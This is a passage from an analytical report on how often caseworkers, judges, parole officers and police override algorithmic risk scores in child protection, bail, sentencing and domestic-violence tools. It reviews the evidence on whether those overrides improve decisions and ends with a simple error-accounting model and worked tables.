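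Six screeners and three supervisors believed the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public services and too low if they had a short one. Black families in the county tend to have longer records, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended it. Five screeners said they also allowed for racial bias in who gets reported.

These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions, and the county had replaced the model in the meantime. One screener said that a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance. The second version, in use since November 2018, no longer used data on public assistance. The screener may still have been right about the scores, because public mental health records can carry some of the same information, but she could easily have been correcting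 for a predictor the model no longer used.

### Colorado teams and a score without a recommendation

Douglas County introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomized trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The centre, a research group in New Zealand, developed the tool with the county. The score runs from 1 to 20, as in Allegheny, but no score triggers a default decision for the teams to override.

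Eiermann and colleagues obtained usable recordings of 41 team meetings from this early period. Teams could see a score for only some of the 207 reports, so the two changed decisions mentioned earlier are out of fewer than 207. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that gave little detail. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team changed its mind. In the other, the team wanted to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open one. A score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy, and she contacted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a joint investigation.

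Teams found scores in the middle of the 1-to-20 scale useless. A caseworker who saw a 12 called it a neutral number and said she did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later left home, which could have helped, but the teams talked only about the score.

In the larger trial, as Eiermann and colleagues summarize it, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. The two changed decisions fit this pattern, since both led toward more intervention. Perhaps a caseworker who closes a report scored 20 worries more about being wrong than one who investigates a report scored 2.

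### Fewer injuries without obedience to the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in another Colorado county, which it does not name but describes as one of the largest in the state. The trial measured what happened to 4,681 children from 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. About 170 staff took turns in teams of around six, and each team had to reach a unanimous decision. The trial randomized by household whether the team could see a score. Teams could choose whether to consult the score, and they did so in at least 73 percent of decisions.

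Hospital visits for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29 percent, among children whose teams could see the score. These teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The second finding is surprising because following the score more closely is the obvious way it could have helped.

Grimon and Mills offer a different explanation. Suppose a team forms an impression of how much danger a child is in. The impression contains some error, so a sensible team does not rely on it completely and stays closer to the average for all children:

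estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × impression

Here γ (gamma) is the reliability of the impression, which equals the variance of true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the average risk is 10, the impression is 18 and γ is 0.5, the estimate is 14. If better information raises γ to 0.75, the estimate becomes 16. The score can provide that information by summarizing a long family history, so the team can concentrate on the new allegation. The team can benefit from this even when it decides against the score.

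The teams' notes support this account. When teams had a score, they wrote more about who had custody, all the children in the household and what was new in the call. The gains were mostly in complicated reports. Children in families that the teams decided not to investigate came to less harm if the team had seen a score, so the teams had become better at choosing which reports to close.

The county in the trial had no formal overrides, but teams sometimes saw a high score and closed the report anyway. Most of the children in those reports later came to little harm. Grimon and Mills estimate that a rule forcing an investigation above a certain score would probably not have helped. They also compared the teams with a best case for an algorithm deciding alone, and the teams did at least as well, though this estimate is imprecise.

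When teams could see the score, the county investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, whereas it had otherwise investigated Black children much more often. This result rests on few cases, because only about 170 of the children (3.6 percent) were recorded as Black.

The main result also calls for some caution. The hospital figures cover only the 3,431 children reported in the first year. Grimon and Mills disclose that they had not planned this restriction in advance, and report that the result also holds for the full sample. Two of the tool's developers led the research program that included the trial. The trial is still the strongest study of its kind here, because it used random assignment and hospital records that neither the teams nor the model had produced. When it ended, the county made the score available for all reports.

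### Effects that faded in a third county

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool used in the previous trial. Because of a technical limitation, teams that met in the morning could see the score, but teams that met in the afternoon could not. The data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 observations, each representing one child in one report.

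The study is a working paper, so its results are provisional. According to the summary, teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk cases and sent more of the remaining ones to a less intrusive track. But one passage in the results section attributes the overall effect to more investigations of low-risk and very-low-risk cases. The regression estimates mostly support the summary. They point to fewer investigations of low-risk and medium-risk cases and no clear change for very-low-risk cases.

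There are also doubts about the method. The summary describes a comparison of morning and afternoon teams before and after the launch, but according to the limitations section, unreliable time records made such a comparison impossible. The main regressions use only 6,845 observations. Morning teams investigated 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, but they saw somewhat different kinds of reports, so part of any difference may not be due to the score.

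Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were strongest in the first months and then weakened, even though teams consulted the score more often. They suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the score or learned to disregard it. The predictions may also have become less accurate. A county that evaluates a new tool after three months could therefore get a result that no longer holds a year later.

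The screen colored the scores from green to red, but the county attached no recommended action to any color. Reports just above the line between orange and red were still more likely to be investigated than reports just below it, although their predicted risks were almost the same. Most other color changes made no difference. Staff may treat a color as a recommendation, at least at the top of the scale. An agency that wants to count overrides should therefore decide beforehand whether red means "investigate".

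Haim and Vaithianathan propose that agencies consider a firmer rule, under which teams investigate high-risk reports unless they record a reason not to. They argue that the score predicted removals from home better than the staff's decisions did. But a score can predict removals well without helping to prevent injuries, and the trial by Grimon and Mills gives reason to doubt that such a rule would protect more children.

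*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomized evaluation in Northampton County that found a clearer response to high scores. The evaluation covered 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months, and supervisors saw the score next to the usual records when they decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. The children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more of them entered foster care, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. A ranking is more useful for allocating attention among cases, as these supervisors did, than for deciding whether one allegation justifies a visit.

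### Employment services

Some employment services use profiling to sort unemployed people by their prospects or by the help they should receive. Clerks in Poland reportedly changed well under 1 percent of computer-assigned profiles, while caseworkers in a Swiss trial reportedly ignored most of the recommendations. If true, these claims mark the opposite ends of the range of override rates. Before either is used in a design document, someone should check the original study for the years it covers, its denominator and what it counted as a change. The same applies to any override rate quoted for Austria or Sweden.

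If both claims are correct, the field of work cannot explain how often staff override scores, since the two groups did similar jobs. It would make more sense to look at what staff had to do when using the system and how much effort it took to disagree with it.

### Why the figures differ so much

Override rates vary in large part because agencies use the tools differently. In Allegheny the flag set a default, so a supervisor who closed a flagged report visibly departed from it. In the two Colorado counties the score was one more piece of information, so closing a report with a score of 19 would not be recorded as an override. An agency can therefore lower its apparent override rate to zero by removing the recommendation, without changing how its staff decide.

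Allegheny also made disagreeing with the score more work than agreeing, because an override required a supervisor and a written reason. Supervisors still overrode the score thousands of times. Staff closed fewer of the highest-risk cases after the launch, but the score and the extra work were introduced together, so their effects cannot be separated in the data. Workers have also described pressure to agree with the tool, which a later section covers.

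Time is a less convincing explanation. Teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, ranging from one minute to 40, and teams in the western county had about 15 minutes. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported more than 80 screening decisions a day in 2024. None of the studies varied the time available, so they cannot show how many minutes a good override takes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite other research in which time pressure made people rely more on automated advice.

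The effect of team discussion may depend mainly on when the team sees the score. In Douglas County, the team discussed the report and reached a view before looking at the score. By then several people had agreed on a decision in front of each other, and the easiest response to a surprising score was to find fault with it. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a team member read out the score after the allegation and before the discussion, so it could shape what people talked about. The counties differed in other ways too, and nobody has tested the order on its own in these offices, but this explanation fits the results of both trials.

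An override rate alone cannot show whether the overrides were any good, so the table sets each one beside the evidence on quality.

| Study | Setting and years | Design and denominator | Overrides or response to the score | Quality of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Allegheny, 2016–2018; county has since changed the model | Case records; children with the mandatory flag | 21.0% overridden, all downward | Racial gap of 9 points, against 20 under an imagined automatic rule and 11.3 before the tool |
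| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Allegheny, 2016–2017; same early model | Case records; cases shown as mandatory | 34% overridden; 43% where the flag was a mistake | Staff caught most scores that were far too low but fewer that were too high |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Douglas County, early period of a tool launched in 2019; since updated | Transcripts on 207 reports, some without a score | No recommendation to override; two decisions changed because of high scores | No data on what happened to the children |
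| Grimon and Mills | Another Colorado county, 2020–2022; score then extended to all reports | Randomized trial; 4,681 children | No recommendation to override; teams consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions | Hospital visits for injuries down 29% |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Unnamed western county, 2020–2023 | Morning and afternoon teams; about 130,000 observations, 6,845 in the main regressions | No recommendation to override; small effects that faded | Uncertain, with contradictions in the text |
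| *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* | Northampton County, 14 months | Randomized evaluation; 4,752 referrals | Supervisors did more for children with the highest scores | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

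## How often judges, prison staff and police override scores

In the American courts and parole offices that researchers have measured, officials override roughly a fifth to a quarter of recommendations. But in the two places with separate figures by type of recommendation, judges rejected about half of those to detain a defendant or demand cash bail. Spanish prison staff and police reportedly accept about 95 percent or more of their tools' recommendations, but that claim still needs confirmation.

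### Where the score comes in

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. She can release him on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money or, in some places, detain him outright. A bail tool predicts whether he would miss a court date or be arrested again, and a rule turns the prediction into a recommendation. When the judge demands money, it is hard to say whether she has chosen release or jail, because the outcome depends on whether the defendant can pay. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes a man who could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

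At sentencing, a low score can support an alternative to prison. The judge must also weigh how serious the crime was and what punishment the person deserves, which a prediction of reoffending doesn't measure. Prison staff use scores to classify prisoners, which can affect where they live and whether they get temporary leave. After prison, a parole officer may use a score to decide how closely to supervise someone.

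Police use risk tools after domestic violence complaints to decide how much protection a victim needs. Overriding a score upward takes more police time, but it gives the victim more protection through extra patrols and restrictions on the suspect.

### Kentucky judges and the effect that faded

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Defendants were scored as low, moderate or high risk, and the recommendation for the first two groups was release. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in 2018. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. By early 2016 more than half of that gain was gone, and Stevenson said judges were returning to their earlier ways.

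In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4. The 13-point gain in release without payment was larger because it includes people who would previously have paid bail and gone home.

None of these numbers is an override rate. If the tool recommends release for someone the judge would have released anyway, the decision counts as agreement in an override rate but does not change the release rate. The gap between 4 and 37 does show that the overrides that limited the reform's effect were upward. Judges continued to detain many people, or set money bail for them, when the tool recommended release.

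Criminal Legal News, an American magazine, reports that later changes in the law gave judges more leeway to ignore recommendations, and that nobody oversaw how they used it. Courts also differed before the reform, when rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely than urban and suburban ones to be in jail awaiting trial, according to a passage from Stevenson in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). Following the same recommendation therefore required a bigger change of habit in some courts than in others.

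The economist Alex Albright looked at which defendants lost out. In her 2019 study, judges rejected the recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant more often if he was Black. Criminal Legal News, which credits the study to Stevenson, quotes her as saying that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. In slides for a later study, Albright reports the same tendency among defendants with identical scores. (That study is mainly about recommendations as cover for judges, which a later section discusses.)

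This looks like selective adherence, although a judge may have known things about a defendant that the score left out. In Allegheny, by contrast, the staff's disagreements with the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white families. Discretion can widen or narrow a racial gap, so an agency has to measure the effect in its own cases.

Kentucky later replaced this score with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use, so the early figures cover only judges' responses to the old score.

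### The same court with and without a score

Judges' decisions often match a tool's recommendations even when the tool has no influence, because both are based partly on the defendant's criminal record. Measuring how much agreement a tool causes therefore requires withholding it in some cases. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, in a randomized trial that ran for two and a half years and ended in late 2019. Judges received a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) report at the first hearing for only half of the eligible defendants.

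The PSA uses age and nine factors from the defendant's criminal history. It gives one score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond (release on a signed promise). The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it.

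*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often decisions differed from the recommendations. The last three rows of the table are calculated from its case counts.

| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge milder than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All departures | 30.1% | 24.5% |
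| Departures where the tool recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Departures where the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cases in which the judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |

Only the right-hand column contains overrides, because the judge saw the tool's recommendations only in those cases. She overrode 24.5 percent of them, and about seven in ten overrides were downward. The override rate alone doesn't show how much the tool influenced her, because her decisions matched its recommendations in 70 percent of cases even when she had no access to it. Showing her the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect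 on decisions.

Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. The second error leaves no trace, because nobody sees how that person would have acted on a signature bond. Randomization offers a way around this. The share of cases with an error is

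P(released and misbehaved) + P(cash bail and would have behaved)

The second term equals the share of all defendants who would have behaved, minus the share whom the judge released and who behaved. The trial assigned cases at random, so the share who would have behaved should be the same in both groups and cancel when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. The difference then depends only on released defendants, whose behavior the court records.

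By this measure, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement from showing the judge the score. Following the PSA in every case would have led to more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have done neither. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

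These results come from interim data in one county. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final report, which is worth comparing with these figures before relying on them. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The county thus extended a tool that had not made decisions measurably better or worse.

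### The few judges who improve on the algorithm

The Dane County researchers could assess the court as a whole, while *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines which judges did well. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's own tool rates defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrest and some form of release for everyone else.

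The judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release, or 18 percent overall. Slightly more than half of all overrides were upward, from release to detention, because only about 16 percent of the cases carried a recommendation to detain. Overrides in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the judges released about as many people as the tool recommended, though not all the same people.

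Angelova and colleagues measured overrides in an unusual way, counting a defendant as released if he got out at any point before trial and as detained otherwise. If a judge set bail that she expected a defendant to pay, and he could not raise the money, his case counted as an upward override. Some of the 12 percent may therefore reflect defendants' inability to pay bail more than judges' disagreement with the tool.

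To judge the quality of the overrides, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of her defendants, and 20 percent of those miss court or are arrested again. Now imagine releasing the 80 percent with the lowest scores instead. If 17 percent of that group would have misbehaved, the judge did 3 points worse than the algorithm:

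difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Holding the release rate fixed makes the comparison fair to both lenient and strict judges, because a judge can do better or worse than the tool only by ranking defendants differently. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking but wants to release more people gets a difference of zero.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random. Among defendants below a given score, some judges release nearly everyone and others release fewer. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if all those defendants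 were released.

On average, overrides made outcomes worse, raising misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with the algorithm. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The *Review of Economic Studies* listing for the paper by Angelova and colleagues gives the same main findings.

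The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an agency could not have told them apart by their override rates. They differed in how they used facts that the tool ignored. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from pretrial services officers, who had noted an aggravating factor in about one case in ten. They also became stricter after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, they attached far more importance to race and other demographic factors, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail.

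The study's estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the better 10 percent reliably, so they don't justify letting only those judges override scores. The only difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which is a poor basis for deciding who may override.

The method also assumes that judges care only about misconduct before trial. The law in this city requires this, and the results hold for missed court dates and new arrests separately. However, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included the prosecutor. Judges with more time and better information might use their discretion better. The city suspended the tool in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

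The tool alone did worse than the judge in Dane County but better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city. The Dane County researchers tested the recommendations as issued, using a cut-off that called for cash bail in 35 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. Angelova and her colleagues ignored the cut-off and tested only the ranking. A tool can rank people well and still recommend harsh treatment for too many of them. The tools, courts and measures of error also differed, so the cut-off probably explains only part of the difference in results.

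### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for felony sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac studied its effects in a 2024 paper. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarizes their finding that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. The two effects roughly offset each other, and Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief had already reported little or no change in incarceration. Judges relied on the score less over time.

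The judges consistently gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested. Those scores tended to be high because youth is a strong predictor of reoffending. The leniency was a mistake as a prediction of reoffending, but it may be sound sentencing, because many people think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Judges were also more lenient towards people who were married or had a job. But they gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice implied, which is much harder to justify.

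Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young people's sentences would have become longer relative to everyone else's. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which is doubtful if judges imprisoned them for reasons not reflected in the score.

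Virginia's sentencing overrides are harder to evaluate than bail overrides. Researchers can check whether a bail judge achieved her one lawful aim, but a sentencing judge has several. Researchers can use a score that predicts only reoffending to measure how often she departs from it, but not to determine whether she was wrong to do so.

### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole officers in Georgia assign people leaving prison to standard, high or specialized supervision. The recommended level is standard for risk scores of 1 to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialized for 9 or 10. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 16,140 cases of people released on parole between 2013 and 2015. Officers overrode the recommendation downward in 12 percent of cases and upward in 11 percent, or almost 24 percent altogether.

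The rates depend on where a person starts. Nobody can go below standard supervision or above specialized, so the top and bottom levels allow overrides in only one direction. Among cases close to a cut-off, officers moved 18 percent of those marked for specialized supervision down and 17 percent of those marked for standard supervision up. For the middle level, they moved 21 percent down and 13 percent up. (One summary table in the paper swaps the total numbers of upward and downward overrides in this group; the detailed table gives these figures.)

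People whom officers moved up to stricter supervision were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years, depending on what else Assamidanov and Powell took into account. Moving people down made no clear difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that stricter supervision worked and that officers had chosen the right people for it. They argue that the true benefit may be even larger, since officers presumably picked people they thought dangerous.

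That argument has a weakness, because people who received upward overrides may have been less likely to be rearrested anyway. They had more convictions for violence and had spent longer in prison, which would worry any officer. But they were also older and had fewer arrests for drug and property crimes than people whose level the officer left alone, and such people are generally less likely to be arrested again for anything. Because the study counts every new felony or misdemeanor arrest, this group could look better after three years even if the extra supervision achieved nothing. The estimated benefit also shrank from 8.0 to 5.2 points as the researchers added more information about each person, which suggests that some of it came from differences between the groups. The paper describes the assignment of officers as random, but its main comparison is between people who received overrides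 and people who did not, and officers decided who received them.

White people made up 43 percent of the cases in which officers followed the tool but 35 percent of the upward overrides. Differences in violent records may explain some of this gap. The study is a working paper, and one of its two authors worked for the department that employs the officers.

### Are professional overrides mostly upward?

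Whether staff in prisons and probation mostly override standard risk instruments upward or downward varies by instrument. In Georgia, the overrides were split almost evenly between the two. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial services officers could recommend an override to the judge with a supervisor's approval, and did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. The common claim that staff mostly override upward and make the predictions less accurate therefore needs checking for each instrument.

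The rules may explain part of the contrast. The Georgia officers made the final decision themselves and would have to do the extra supervision. The pretrial officers only advised the judge, so an upward recommendation had little downside for them and protected them if the defendant later hurt someone.

Overrides can also look less accurate than they were, because they can change the outcomes used to judge them. Suppose officers move 100 people from standard to high supervision because they expect 60 of them to reoffend. The closer supervision prevents ten of them from reoffending, so only 50 do. An evaluator who checks predictions against outcomes will conclude that the officers overestimated the danger and that the original score was more accurate than the corrected one. The figures would be the same if supervision had no effect and the officers had been too pessimistic. To tell these cases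 apart, the evaluator has to compare the group with similar people who did not get the extra supervision, ideally chosen at random.

Many prison systems set a range within which they expect overrides to fall, and a later section covers how to use one.

### Prison staff and police in Spain

Catalonia's prison service uses RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to commit another violent crime. Staff consider the result when making decisions such as whether to grant temporary leave or release. Spain's Interior Ministry runs VioGén for women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer answers questions about the case, and the system proposes a risk level that determines what protection the police offer.

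Staff reportedly accept about 95 percent or more of both tools' outputs. These figures, like the Polish and Swiss employment figures, need checking at the source, especially for whether they include routine reassessments in which nothing had changed.

Even a confirmed override rate would not measure how well officers review the scores. If officers change 5 percent of the risk levels and 10 percent are wrong, at least half of the errors remain, even if every change is correct. If only 2 percent are wrong, the same officers could be correcting every error and also making some unnecessary changes.

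VioGén officers could also raise a risk level without recording an override, because they supply the answers that the system uses to calculate it. An officer who believes a woman is in more danger than the proposed level suggests could change an answer they were unsure of. The level would rise, and the record would show that the officer agreed with it. Inspectors should therefore look for answers that officers changed shortly before confirming the result.

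The ministry revised VioGén in 2025. Anyone comparing figures from before and after the revision should first check whether the current protocol lets officers lower a level as well as raise it. If officers can only raise it, those who think a level is too high must leave it unchanged, and a count of accepted levels will treat them as agreeing.

### Why judges depart often and police rarely

If the Spanish figures are right, police change perhaps one rating in 20, while American judges reject one recommendation in four or five. Part of that difference may come from the mix of recommendations. The mid-Atlantic judges overrode only 12 percent of the recommendations to release, and police officers would likewise have little reason to object to a tool that rates most cases as low or moderate risk. A fair comparison would use the override rates for severe recommendations in both settings.

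Georgia's parole officers overrode their tool about as often as the judge in Dane County, so employees can evidently disagree with a tool often if their employer allows it. Job security therefore may not fully explain the remaining differences in override rates, although judges are more independent than police officers, who have a chain of command. Judges do not work for the agency that bought the tool, and RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that most places offer the recommendations as advice and generally cannot require judges to follow them.

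Judges also face pressure. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that politicized systems for choosing and retaining judges discourage them from following recommendations to release. A judge who faces an election has reason to fear that a defendant she releases will commit a murder. She can override scores easily because she is independent of the agency, but voters make it safer for her to override toward detention than toward release.

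Time pressure explains override rates less well than one might expect. The mid-Atlantic judges overrode nearly a fifth of the recommendations in hearings of under five minutes, though most of the judges did so badly. Haste may harm the quality of overrides more than it reduces their number, but neither these studies nor those in child protection tested that.

The visibility of errors probably matters more. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who commits a crime, but nobody finds out when she jails someone who would have behaved. That should lead to upward overrides, which fits Kentucky but not Dane County, where most overrides were downward. In both places, judges stayed close to their earlier practice. Kentucky's tool recommended far more releases than judges were used to granting, and Dane County's recommended more cash bail than the judge imposed without it. An agency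 that introduces a tool stricter or milder than its staff should expect many overrides in the opposite direction, however accurate the predictions are.

If a police officer lowers a woman's risk level and she is then attacked, the record shows that he made the change. Raising the level is safer for him but uses patrol hours that his station may not have. Accepting the proposed level avoids the extra hours and lets him say he followed the system if she is attacked. This is a plausible explanation for why police would rarely disagree with the system, but establishing it would take interviews or a trial.

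An asterisk in the table marks any percentage that is not based on reviewers' own decisions about all the recommendations they were shown. Those percentages should not be ranked against the others.

| Study or tool | Setting and years | What the figure counts | Overrides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Bail, Dane County, trial to 2019; PSA then extended to all eligible defendants in custody | 948 cases with the score shown | 24.5%, mostly downward | No significant gain in accuracy |
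| Angelova and colleagues | Bail, mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020; tool suspended in 2020 | * 37,855 cases, by whether the defendant got out | 18%: 54% of recommendations to detain, 12% of those to release | About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Bail, Kentucky, from 2011; score since replaced | * Change in the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants | No override rate; mostly upward | Releases up 4 points, against 37 with full compliance |
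| Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 paper | Sentencing, Virginia, from 2003 | * Change in sentences after the score arrived | No override rate; milder for the young, harsher for Black defendants | Little change in incarceration; reliance on the score fell |
| Assamidanov and Powell | Parole supervision, Georgia, 2013–2015 | 16,140 parole cases | 24%, almost evenly split | Fewer new arrests after upward overrides, perhaps because of who received them |
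| RisCanvi | Prisons, Catalonia | * Unconfirmed | Reportedly about 5% or less | Unknown |
| VioGén | Police protection, Spain; revised in 2025 | * Unconfirmed | Reportedly about 5% or less | Unknown |

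## Deciding whether case-by-case review will reduce errors

An override rate counts disagreements, and some disagreements make a decision worse. Before relying on review, a designer should estimate how many errors reviewers will correct and how many they will introduce. Three numbers are enough for a first estimate:

- p is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- h is the hit rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct.
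- f is the false-override rate, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly overturn.

Out of all cases, reviewers put right a share of p × h and spoil a share of (1 − p) × f. Review therefore reduces errors only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, 10 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers correct 40 percent of the wrong ones. The result then depends on f:

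| | f = 3% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors corrected | 400 | 400 |
| New errors made | 270 | 450 |
| Errors after review | 870 | 1,050 |
| Override rate | 6.7% | 8.5% |

When f is 5 percent, review leaves the office with 50 more errors than it would have had without review. This office also has more overrides than the one where review helps, so an inspector who took frequent overrides as a sign of careful review would rate it higher.

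Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 10 percent are wrong. Reviewers correct a share h of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly override a share f of the correct ones. Each percentage point of h removes 10 errors, while each point of f adds 90. Review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are right. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, review breaks even when f equals p × h ÷ (1 − p). With h at 40 percent, f must stay below 4.4 percent, or below 0.8 percent if only 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong.

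The test works only if someone can say which recommendations were wrong. That is feasible when a benefits rule has one right answer, but much harder in child protection and sentencing. If there are many possible outcomes, such as different numbers of care hours, an override counts as a hit only if the final decision is right. (A later section covers how to estimate h and f.)

Telling staff to override more often does not necessarily help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. In such tasks, people who become more suspicious usually catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms. Suppose managers urge the reviewers in the better office to be more critical, and h rises from 40 to 50 percent while f rises from 3 to 6 percent. The reviewers now correct 500 errors but introduce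 540. To raise h without also raising f, they need cues that distinguish wrong recommendations from correct ones, and enough time and training to notice them.

### Seven medical studies

Studies of public agencies rarely report all three numbers, but medical studies often do. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive an equivalent condition for yes-or-no decisions and apply their framework to seven studies of clinicians. In each study, the clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

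| Task | p | h | f | Errors corrected | Errors made | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 1,199 | 424 | 15% |
| Small bowel lesions | 19% | 39% | 10% | 339 | 360 | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 72 | 102 | 21% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 546 | 360 | 21% |
| Intestinal bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16% | 414 | 702 | 22% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 55 | 25 | 28% |
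| Knee scans (MRI) | 20% | 66% | 20% | 203 | 249 | 29% |

Case-by-case review reduced errors in three studies but not in the other four, and the override rate did not predict the result. Clinicians overrode the AI about equally often in the studies of colorectal and small bowel lesions, but their overrides removed a net 775 errors in one study and added a net 21 in the other.

In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts show that clinicians in these studies made more errors by keeping their own wrong diagnoses than by accepting the AI's. When clinicians started with the right diagnosis and the AI gave wrong advice, they kept their diagnosis at least 84 percent of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they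 still kept their diagnosis in 59 to 84 percent of cases.

The percentages do not apply to a benefits office, because five of the seven studies used a simulated AI and reading scans differs from reading case files. But the choice of comparison matters there too. In every study, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, even though in four of the studies the AI alone would have done better still. If the law requires a person to decide, the agency should also compare reviewers who see the algorithm's output with staff who do not.

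### When one error is worse than another

The simple test counts all errors equally. But a disabled person who wrongly loses home care may end up in hospital, while a wrong grant costs the agency some money. The agency might therefore decide that a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong grant.

The office with f at 5 percent, where review did harm, might have had this mix of cases:

| | Recommended refusals | Recommended grants |
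|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 250 wrong refusals | 150 wrong grants |
| New errors made | 300 wrong grants | 150 wrong refusals |
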